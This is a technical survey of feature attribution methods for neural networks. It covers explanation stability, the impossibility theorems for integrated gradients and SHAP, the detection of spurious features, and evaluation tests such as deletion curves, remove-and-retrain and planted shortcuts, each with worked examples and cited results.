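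Integrated gradients can fail a test of implementation invariance only through numerical error, because equal functions have equal gradients. Its low score therefore shows that two classifiers can agree on most labels and still compute different functions, although Zafar and colleagues conclude that the methods fail the test. They suggest a likely reason for the difference between the classifiers. A review often contains several words that each support the same label, so one classifier can rely on "great" and the other on "love".

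### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for pairs of images that look the same to people and get the same label from the network but have different explanations. They tested simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average for all three methods.

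That figure makes the maps seem less stable than they looked. The top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph, so small shifts in the scores can replace many of them. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Changes designed to alter the explanation had much larger effects. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one such change moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

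Explanations by training examples were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues applied influence functions to a classifier of roses and sunflowers, and altered 200 test images by the same small amount. Random changes lowered the rank correlation between the influence scores before and after to about 0.8. After targeted changes, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. In one case, the most influential images for a sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the classifier's confidence in the sunflower label had increased.

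Ghorbani and colleagues say that the gradient maps are correct both before and after the change, so these results don't necessarily discredit the methods. The network's sensitivity really is different at the new image. To a first approximation, changing the input by $\delta$ changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the gradient never changes. In a deep network with many thousands of inputs, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the gradient.

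Suppose the output is the larger of two features. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of (1, 0) at the input (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). The inputs are nearly the same and the output is 1.00 both times, but the scores have swapped. Both explanations are accurate about the gradients, because only the larger feature affects the output when it changes slightly. But a user who concluded from the first explanation that the second feature was irrelevant would be wrong, since setting the first feature to 0 would only lower the output to 0.99. Switching the features on one at a time and averaging each feature's contribution over both orders gives (0.505, 0.495) for the first input and (0.495, 0.505) for the second, so the scores barely change.

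The instability in this example therefore depends on the method as well as the function. For this reason, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that any claim about stability should name the attribution method. In its example, a classifier detects COVID-19 pneumonia equally well before and after fine-tuning, but its Grad-CAM maps move to other parts of the scan. Nobody can tell using only one method whether the classifier or the method caused the shift.

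Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, give direct evidence that a network's reasoning can change while its label stays the same. Their sentiment model has two stages. The first selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second predicts the label from only those words, so anyone can check what the label was based on. They replaced up to 10% of the words with close synonyms, keeping the label the same and searching for the replacements that would change the selection most. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version for which the model selected none of the same words. With up to 20% of the words replaced, this rose to 50.5%.

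These percentages come from a search for the worst case, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does. They still undermine the usual inference that a method is unfaithful if its scores are unstable. Ju and colleagues point out that agreement on a label is a weak sign of similar reasoning, since even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time when there are two classes. They suggest testing methods on networks trained to resist small input changes and leaving out predictions with low confidence. Lyu and colleagues advise against using stability to measure faithfulness at all, though they think stability may help people understand explanations.

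Stable explanations can also be unfaithful. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that developers can make a language model's gradient explanations misleading while keeping almost all of its predictions the same (99% and 98% on two tasks).

### Checking how stable an explanation is

The simplest check is to run the method again on the same network and input. Any difference between the two explanations then comes from the method, for example because SmoothGrad averaged too few noisy copies of the input. This is the only case in which instability alone is evidence against the method or its settings.

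Trying several baselines shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. For a photograph, a developer might try a black image, the average colour and a blurred copy, all converted to the encoding that the network receives. Reporting these results separately is better than averaging them, because each baseline compares the photograph with something different. The developer can also shift the data and the baseline by the same constant, adjust the biases to compensate, and confirm that the scores stay the same. If they don't, the preprocessing code probably has a mistake.

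To test the effect of noise, a developer can make several slightly altered copies of the input, keep those for which the network's probability hardly changes, and compare their explanations. Comparing regions as well as single pixels avoids exaggerating small shifts. Text is harder, as Lyu and colleagues note, because a synonym may have a very different representation, and adding noise to an embedding may produce a vector that matches no real token. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampling algorithm that works with any attribution method and estimates how likely the prediction is to stay the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. This tests whether the selected features are enough to keep the prediction stable, but not whether the attribution scores are stable.

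Comparing networks trained with different seeds (the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data) is useful for claims about what networks learn from a dataset. It is less useful for a claim about one deployed network, which may differ from its retrained copies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. In its experiment with 50 models trained on the same tabular data with different seeds, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable under SHAP, a method that averages a feature's contribution over subsets of the other features. Averaging the scores over many models made the ranking more stable, but an average describes the group and may be wrong about any one model.

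Explanations are often more stable when they score larger units of the input. In *More Than Words* (2021), sentence scores were usually more stable than token scores. In one comparison of two seeds, the top quarter of sentences was identical for 53% of the texts. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied gradient attribution to networks that plan delivery routes. Across four seeds, the most important stop was the same for two networks only about half the time. The most important family of features was the same 95% to 99% of the time for one architecture, but only about 63% for others.

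However, high agreement between seeds is not a reason to prefer a method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared explanations across ten BERT models and called its own method more robust than gradient methods because its scores varied less. But an edge detector would produce identical explanations for different image classifiers, because its output doesn't depend on the classifier.

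A developer should report an explanation's scores with their spread, and state the method, baselines, noise level and number of seeds. Suppose that in the film review, "great" scored between 1.1 and 1.6 over three baselines and five seeds and ranked first in 14 of the 15 runs, while "love" scored between −0.2 and 0.9. The developer could then report that "great" consistently supported the positive label under this method, but not whether "love" did.

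## What an attribution score tells you about the model's behaviour

Even a stable attribution score can mislead a user about what the model would do with a different input. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether a hospital's stamp on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, but the scores may not answer either question. Published studies have nevertheless drawn such conclusions from scores. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* interprets a positive attribution as meaning that the feature generally raises the predicted risk. A 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials took scores near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial.

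Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite the cancer study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in a journal in 2024) and prove that such inferences are not valid in general. Their results cover both integrated gradients and SHAP.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose three models each take one feature, $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The model $f$ outputs $x$. The model $g$ rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 2.5 at $x = 1.5$, then falls with a slope of −1 to 2 at $x = 2$. The model $h$ falls from 2 at the baseline to 1.5 at $x = 1.5$, then rises with a slope of 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at $x = 2$ minus its output at $x = 0$.

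| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $g$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| $h$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Raising $x$ to 2.1 raises $f$ to 2.1 and lowers $g$ to 1.9, although both functions have a score of 2. $h$ is identical to $f$ near the input, but its score is 0.

### The question as a test between two hypotheses

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output follows one pattern, such as rising, as the feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The alternative is that it follows another pattern, such as falling. The user decides whether to reject the null hypothesis by applying a rule, which may be partly random, to the attribution scores alone.

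Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over every model that fits the hypothesis in question. A user who ignored the scores and rejected the null hypothesis 30% of the time would have a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing at any other rate would also give two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem states that for a rich enough class of models, no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

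$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, it gives each feature the same score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

The proof needs two models with the same scores, one rising and one falling, like $f$ and $g$. Any rule based only on these scores rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $r$ for both models, so its specificity is at most $1 - r$ and its sensitivity is at most $r$.

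Such a pair exists for any two patterns. To build each function, we fix the pattern within $\delta$ of the input, attach a straight line outside that range, and tilt the line until the average output over the baseline gives the desired score. For several features, we add up functions built this way, and linearity keeps their scores separate. Since this works for any score, a model's output can rise near the input even when the score is −100.

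### What the theorem assumes

The baseline must put some weight outside the range the user asks about, or the line could not be tilted. A black image or a training set normally meets this condition. In the example, moving the baseline to 1.9 would give $f$ a score of 0.1 and $g$ a score of −0.1, which tells them apart. But this only compares the model's outputs at two nearby points, which a user could do without an attribution method.

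The proof also requires the class of models to contain the functions it uses. Large enough ReLU networks meet this requirement because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models do not, and for them a user who takes the baseline into account can tell from the score whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. For example, for $y = 2x$ with a baseline of 3 and an input of 1, the score is $2(1 - 3) = -4$, even though raising $x$ raises the output.

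Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous features and expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, so it doesn't directly cover criteria that a trial either applies or drops. A zero score can still mislead for such criteria. Suppose that applying either of two criteria alone improves the result by 1, but applying both leaves it unchanged. When both are applied, each gets a Shapley value (the score that SHAP computes) of 0, because it adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. Yet dropping just one of them would improve the result by 1.

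### Small changes and large ones

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient depends only on the function very close to the input. The gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it shows which way each output will move when the input increases slightly. Integrated gradients and SHAP fail to show this even for tiny changes, because their scores still depend on a distant baseline.

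Bilodeau and colleagues state the gradient's advantage a little too strongly. They claim that a single distance $\delta$ exists within which the gradient can be used to separate sensitive models from insensitive ones without error, but in their proof they choose $\delta$ separately for each model. For any fixed $\delta$, some model is flat at the input but rises steeply at a distance of $\delta/2$, and its gradient at the input is zero, the same as a constant model's. The gradient is reliable for a given distance only if the slope can't change too quickly within that distance.

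Larger changes are harder still. Lowering $x$ from 2 to 1 lowers $g$ to 1.67, but its slope at 2 predicts a rise to 3. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. Suppose that the model's slope never exceeds $L$ and that somewhere in a range of length $\delta$ the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$. The output must then stay changed for a distance of $\varepsilon / L$ on either side of that point. Testing $n$ random points detects the change with probability

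$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raises a false alarm. For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five points give a probability of 92%. The limit on the slope does not explain this success, since the impossibility theorem holds with the same limit.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs give a 90% probability of hitting the region where the output changes. This is optimistic because their formula ignores the edges of the range. If the output changes only in one corner, that region is 1,024 times smaller, and the same probability requires over 20 million runs. But a developer who only wants to know what happens without the watermark can remove it and run the model once more.

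### How often scores mislead

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that misleading models are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the score and the slope differ in sign for the simple functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at $x = 1$, using baseline values that average zero and whose $n$th powers average between ½ and 1. The signs differ for more than a quarter of the functions. For example, $x^2 - x$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$, but with baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 its average score is −0.64. This result is only weak evidence about networks trained on real data, because the researchers chose both the functions and the baselines, and the functions are far simpler than neural networks.

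Their experiments address that gap. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three sets of small images. On each, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on the seven classification datasets ranged from 80% to 100%. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. These measurements gave the correct answers to two questions:

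- Does the model give a higher output, on average, when the feature increases than when it decreases?
- Does the output vary more than it does for 80% of a comparison set of changes?

The next test measured how well each method's scores predicted the answers, using 40 cut-offs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The results were similar for changes of 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

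The tabular results are the better evidence, because on tabular data some local methods could be used to answer questions that integrated gradients and SHAP could not. It is surprising that gradients failed on images, since changing one pixel by a tenth of its range is close to the tiny change that gradients should handle well. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that they failed because the image networks were more complex. Rounding may also have contributed, because the researchers found that smaller changes did not affect the output at all.

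### What the scores can still answer

In the worked example, 2 is the right score for both $f$ and $g$ if we want to know how far the output is above its baseline value. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* describes integrated gradients as capturing how the output changes while the features move from the baseline to their observed values. The theorem is not a reason to avoid integrated gradients for such questions, as when a doctor compares a scan with a healthy version of it.

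With several features, though, users can't infer even from a score measured from the baseline how the output would change if one feature alone returned to its baseline value. Suppose the output is $x_1 - 1.5x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Integrated gradients and SHAP both give $x_1$ a score of 0.25, but resetting $x_1$ to 0 raises the output from −0.5 to 0. Increasing $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2$ is small and lowers it when $x_2$ is large, and the score averages the two effects.

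A feature can get a score of zero even when the output depends on it. In the earlier example, where the output is the smaller of two features with values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the larger feature a score of zero. Yet resetting that feature to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Replies and later theorems

The 2022 theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

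Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question the requirements themselves. They prove that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and a score of zero for irrelevant features together determine every score. The relevant feature must receive the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Every method that meets both requirements therefore gives $f$ and $g$ the same score.

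Their alternative drops completeness and builds scores from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. With only one feature, this is just the output, so $f$ and $g$ would still get the same score, and dropping completeness is therefore not enough to reveal the direction of an effect.

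*VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a local, variance-based score so that a model's behaviour far from the input no longer affects the explanation. This addresses the main problem the theorem exposes, but variance has no sign. Near $x = 2$, the outputs of $f$ and $g$ vary by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a score based only on variance would show that the feature matters, but not whether increasing it raises or lowers the output.

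Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the pessimism to gradients. They start with all the models in a class that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Whether it does so depends on the class:

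- Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the size of the gradient is limited. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change.
- SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. It is uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees if their depth is unlimited, so interactions between features are not the only cause of the problem.

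The proofs alter a model in regions so small that the sample almost certainly misses them. Any finite number of explanations can therefore fail to narrow the possible predictions on the sample at all. This standard is demanding because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. A user might reasonably think it unlikely that a network would change its behaviour in a tiny region around every explained input. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work, and they accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code.

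If knowledge of the model makes an explanation informative, the provider could supply that knowledge. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a card to the explanation that states which conclusions are safe. In one example, an explanation recommends that a rejected loan applicant save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and warns that a change of job might alter the decision. The model here is a decision tree, so the provider can read these limits from its branches, but finding such limits for a large neural network is much harder.

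### Can people find spurious features?

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal such a feature to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of images and trained networks to rely on it. When they added the feature to images from other classes, these networks switched their prediction to the marked class over 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal networks.

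The next table shows how closely heat maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, measured by structural similarity (maximum 1).

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
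| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the network that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on the blurred background.

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images. For the hand X-rays, the two networks' maps of such images differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and most developers have no normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic that some explanations can expose unknown spurious features, but it also compares explanations from networks with and without the fault, so it has the same practical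 difficulty.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend using a dog classifier. Some were warned about possible spurious features. Among those not warned, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

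When warned, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal networks a median rating of 4 and the faulty ones 3. People who saw influential training examples gave both a median rating of 3. Only people who saw TCAV scores, which measure sensitivity to a named concept, rejected the faulty networks, with a median rating of 2. But TCAV requires the developer to have thought of the tag, and a developer who has thought of it could also cover it and see whether the prediction changes.

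### Which inferences follow

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" that a zero score can conflate. A feature may have no effect on the output for any input, no effect near the given input, or merely a zero derivative at that input. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse, and a zero gradient establishes only the last. For example, $x^2$ has a zero gradient at 0 but changes as soon as $x$ moves away from 0.

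A non-zero score doesn't show that a feature is related to the correct label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many attribution methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first to remove the noise, so the second reading gets a non-zero score. That score correctly shows that the model uses the second reading, but it isn't evidence that the noise predicts the label.

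In the table, "path" means the straight line from the baseline to the input.

| Score | Follows for integrated gradients | Follows for a plain gradient | Follows for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The feature's change along the path raised the output on balance | A small enough increase in the feature raises the output | A large increase would raise the output, or removing the feature would lower it |
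| Zero | The feature's change along the path had no net effect | The output has no slope in this feature at the input | The model ignores the feature |
| Negative | The feature's change along the path lowered the output on balance | A small enough increase in the feature lowers the output | A large increase would lower the output, or removing the feature would raise it |

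## Testing an explanation method on your own model

Published rankings are a poor guide to choosing an explanation method, because the order changes with the model, the task and the test. A developer therefore has to test the candidate methods on the network to be explained, or on a very similar one. Most tests remove part of the input and compare the change in the output with the score the method gave that part. The results depend heavily on how the part is removed and on whether the network was trained on such altered inputs.

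### Deleting what the explanation highlights

To draw a deletion curve, a developer ranks the features by score, deletes them one step at a time starting with the highest, and records the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the top-ranked features first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

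DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, built two measures on the same idea. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, $r$ the tokens that the explanation selects and $x \setminus r$ the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should suffer without the selected tokens. Sufficiency should be low, because those tokens should preserve the prediction by themselves. Suppose the film-review classifier gives these probabilities:

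| Text that remains | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.94 |
| Everything except "great" | 0.91 |
| Everything except "love" | 0.92 |
| Everything except "great" and "love" | 0.45 |
| Only "great" | 0.90 |
| Only "great" and "love" | 0.93 |

An explanation that selects only "great" has a comprehensiveness of 0.03 and a sufficiency of 0.04. One that selects both words has 0.49 and 0.01. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the drops. With $r_k$ for the tokens deleted by step $k$ and $K$ for the number of steps, the average is

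$$\frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k) \right].$$

These measures assume that deleting an important feature changes the model's output, which fails when features duplicate each other. Zhou and colleagues point out that with an OR function of two active inputs, deleting one input leaves the output unchanged, so whichever input is deleted first appears useless.

The raw numbers are also hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues reported results for random scores. On film reviews, simple gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.142, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.077 for gradients, 0.036 for attention weights and 0.029 for random scores, so attention was barely better than random on this measure. Sufficiency scores on MultiRC, for which lower is better, were 0.064 for gradients,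 0.052 for attention weights and 0.081 for random scores. LIME had a much higher comprehensiveness on MultiRC, at 0.213, but the test suits LIME because LIME computes its scores by removing words and measuring how the output changes.

### Inputs the network has never seen

A text with half its words missing, or a photograph covered in grey patches, is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change either because the network lost important evidence or because the input is unusual.

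Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

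A steep deletion curve is weak evidence for a pixel ranking unless it is clearly steeper than the curve for random deletion. Even then, a method can gain an advantage by selecting pixels whose removal makes the image especially unlike the network's training data.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' answer was to let a network learn from the altered images. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

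1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels in each image, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other shares, for several training runs and for a random ranking.

A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the method. The full study required 2,700 training runs, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets.

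Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking or an edge detector, and often did worse than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random, but two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The test measures a different network from the one the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may have carried the same information. Zhou and colleagues show that in the second case the test can reject a correct explanation. This happens if the original network used only feature $x_1$ and a new network does equally well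 with only $x_2$.

Hooker and colleagues' check on artificial data illustrates the problem, although they count it as support for ROAR. They generated 16 features that all contained noise from a shared source, only four of which also contained the signal. Their worst possible ranking put the 12 features without signal first. Deleting features in that order quickly lowered the original linear model's accuracy, while retrained models stayed accurate until the signal features were deleted. But a linear model fitted to such data will generally use the 12 features without signal to subtract the shared noise, as with the suppressor variables described earlier. Deleting them damages the original model, so the ranking was not the worst explanation of that model. ROAR correctly measured which features a new model would need.

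Retraining also favours smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished heat maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute this to a preference for blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets and in ROAD, a variant of the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that its own method scored slightly below two others on ROAR, and that smoothing the method's maps closed the gap.

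This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a method removes scattered pixels, a new network can fill in the gaps from adjacent pixels, but removing one solid patch takes away the whole object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful variants removed whole objects.

### The re-examination of November 2025

Cai and colleagues found another cause of the poor results, which involves negative scores. Suppose a feature appears in images of classes A and B, and counts against A and for B. If the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, the feature disappears from the images of B but stays in the images of A. A retrained network can then learn that an image with the feature always belongs to class A. In one image of a handwritten 7, the pixels left after removal formed a 1.

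They propose ranking features by the absolute value of their scores, or reversing the test by keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest. The next table gives the accuracy of retrained networks when 10% of the pixels remain. Accuracy should be low when the top-ranked pixels are removed and high when they are kept.

| Ranking | Digits, top removed | Digits, top kept | STL10 photographs, top removed | STL10 photographs, top kept |
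|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

On the digits, integrated gradients is the worst method by one version of the test and the best by the other.

The sign problem may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because squared scores have no sign. It can't explain most of that success, since Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone lifted the basic methods only slightly above random. How concentrated the removed pixels were probably mattered more.

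Cai and colleagues also make the test about 100 times faster by fine-tuning the original network instead of fully retraining it. They freeze every layer except the last, which they fine-tune on a tenth of the training data for a tenth of the usual time. The result also stays closer to the network being explained, since the frozen layers can't learn to use features they previously ignored.

The argument for the reversed test is partly circular. Its proponents prefer it because it ranks integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the plain gradient, as they expected from theory, so the test's results aren't independent evidence for that ranking. The scores used to choose pixels also depend on the class being explained, so a retrained network could learn to recognise the class from the pattern of surviving pixels, whatever those pixels contain.

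The expected ranking did not hold everywhere. On SwinT, an image transformer, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random. Cai and colleagues suggest cancellation as one explanation. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the gradient is zero all along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1), so both features score zero, even though setting either one to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points on the path improved the results.

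### Planting a shortcut

The tests so far lack a known right answer. A developer can create one by altering the training data so that the network has to use a particular feature. This is the idea behind the artificial tokens of Bastings and colleagues:

1. Choose a rule. One special token may set the label by its presence, it may do so only when a second special token is present, or the order of two special tokens may set the label.
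2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and relabel the texts by the rule. These texts enlarge the dataset by 20%.
3. For rules with two tokens, also insert one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that it predicts nothing by itself.
4. Train one network on the mixture and another on the original data.
5. Test both on new texts whose labels follow only from the rule. The first network should be almost always right and the second should be right half the time.
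6. Explain the first network's predictions, and count how many of the top-ranked tokens are the planted ones.

The fifth step shows that the network learned the rule and would not have got the answer from anything else in those texts. All the networks passed. The next table shows what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted, for an easy case and a hard one.

| Method | BERT, one token, short reviews | BERT, token in context, long reviews | LSTM, one token, short reviews | LSTM, token in context, long reviews |
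|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

A developer who tested only the LSTM with one token would conclude that all five methods work. On BERT, the gradient norm beats methods that most researchers consider more advanced. The task also matters, since on the LSTM the gradient norm found the single planted token in at least 95% of film reviews but in only 37% of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

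Small settings can matter more than the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm reduced its score from 0.87 or more to at most 0.46, but raising the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 usually changed nothing. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients matched gradient times input in all nine BERT tests. Normalization may be the reason. It can make the gradients along the line from zero to the input differ only in length, and averaging such gradients doesn't change the ranking.

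These figures come from one training run for each network, so small differences may be due to chance. The planted tokens are also new to the vocabulary and fully determine the label, which real evidence rarely does.

Zhou and colleagues use a stricter version for images. They first assign the labels at random, which makes the original content useless, and then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to one class. If a fraction $q$ of the new labels match the old ones, no network can expect an accuracy above the larger of $q$ and $1 - q$ without using the alteration. The score for a heat map is the share of its total attribution that falls inside the altered region $F$:

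$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The region must include every place where an alteration could have appeared, because a network can legitimately use the absence of a watermark as evidence. Yang (2019) had earlier built a dataset to make some features more important than others, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Yang assumes that a network classifying backgrounds must use an object that predicts the label, but Zhou and colleagues object that the network could rely on the background alone.

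One study trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart with the help of blurring, a change in brightness or hue, noise, or a watermark in part of the image. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy and so must have relied almost entirely on the alteration. Nearly all of the attribution should therefore have fallen inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, averaged 69%, while an even spread would have scored 40%, the average share of the image that the regions covered. The methods did no better on faint alterations than on obvious ones, although developers most need help finding the faint ones.

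Attention weights did even worse. Zhou and colleagues changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" for one class and "a" for the other. A network learned to use this difference to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

One recommended check is a "dry run" of any explanation method on a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature. This is good advice, but the result applies only to faults like the one planted in that network. For example, a method that finds a watermark may still miss a change in hue.

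### Holding the amount of retained text equal

Tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score favour methods that give every token a high score. In their January 2026 paper, Huang and Chan found that on film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on the older sufficiency measure, at 0.132 against 0.089.

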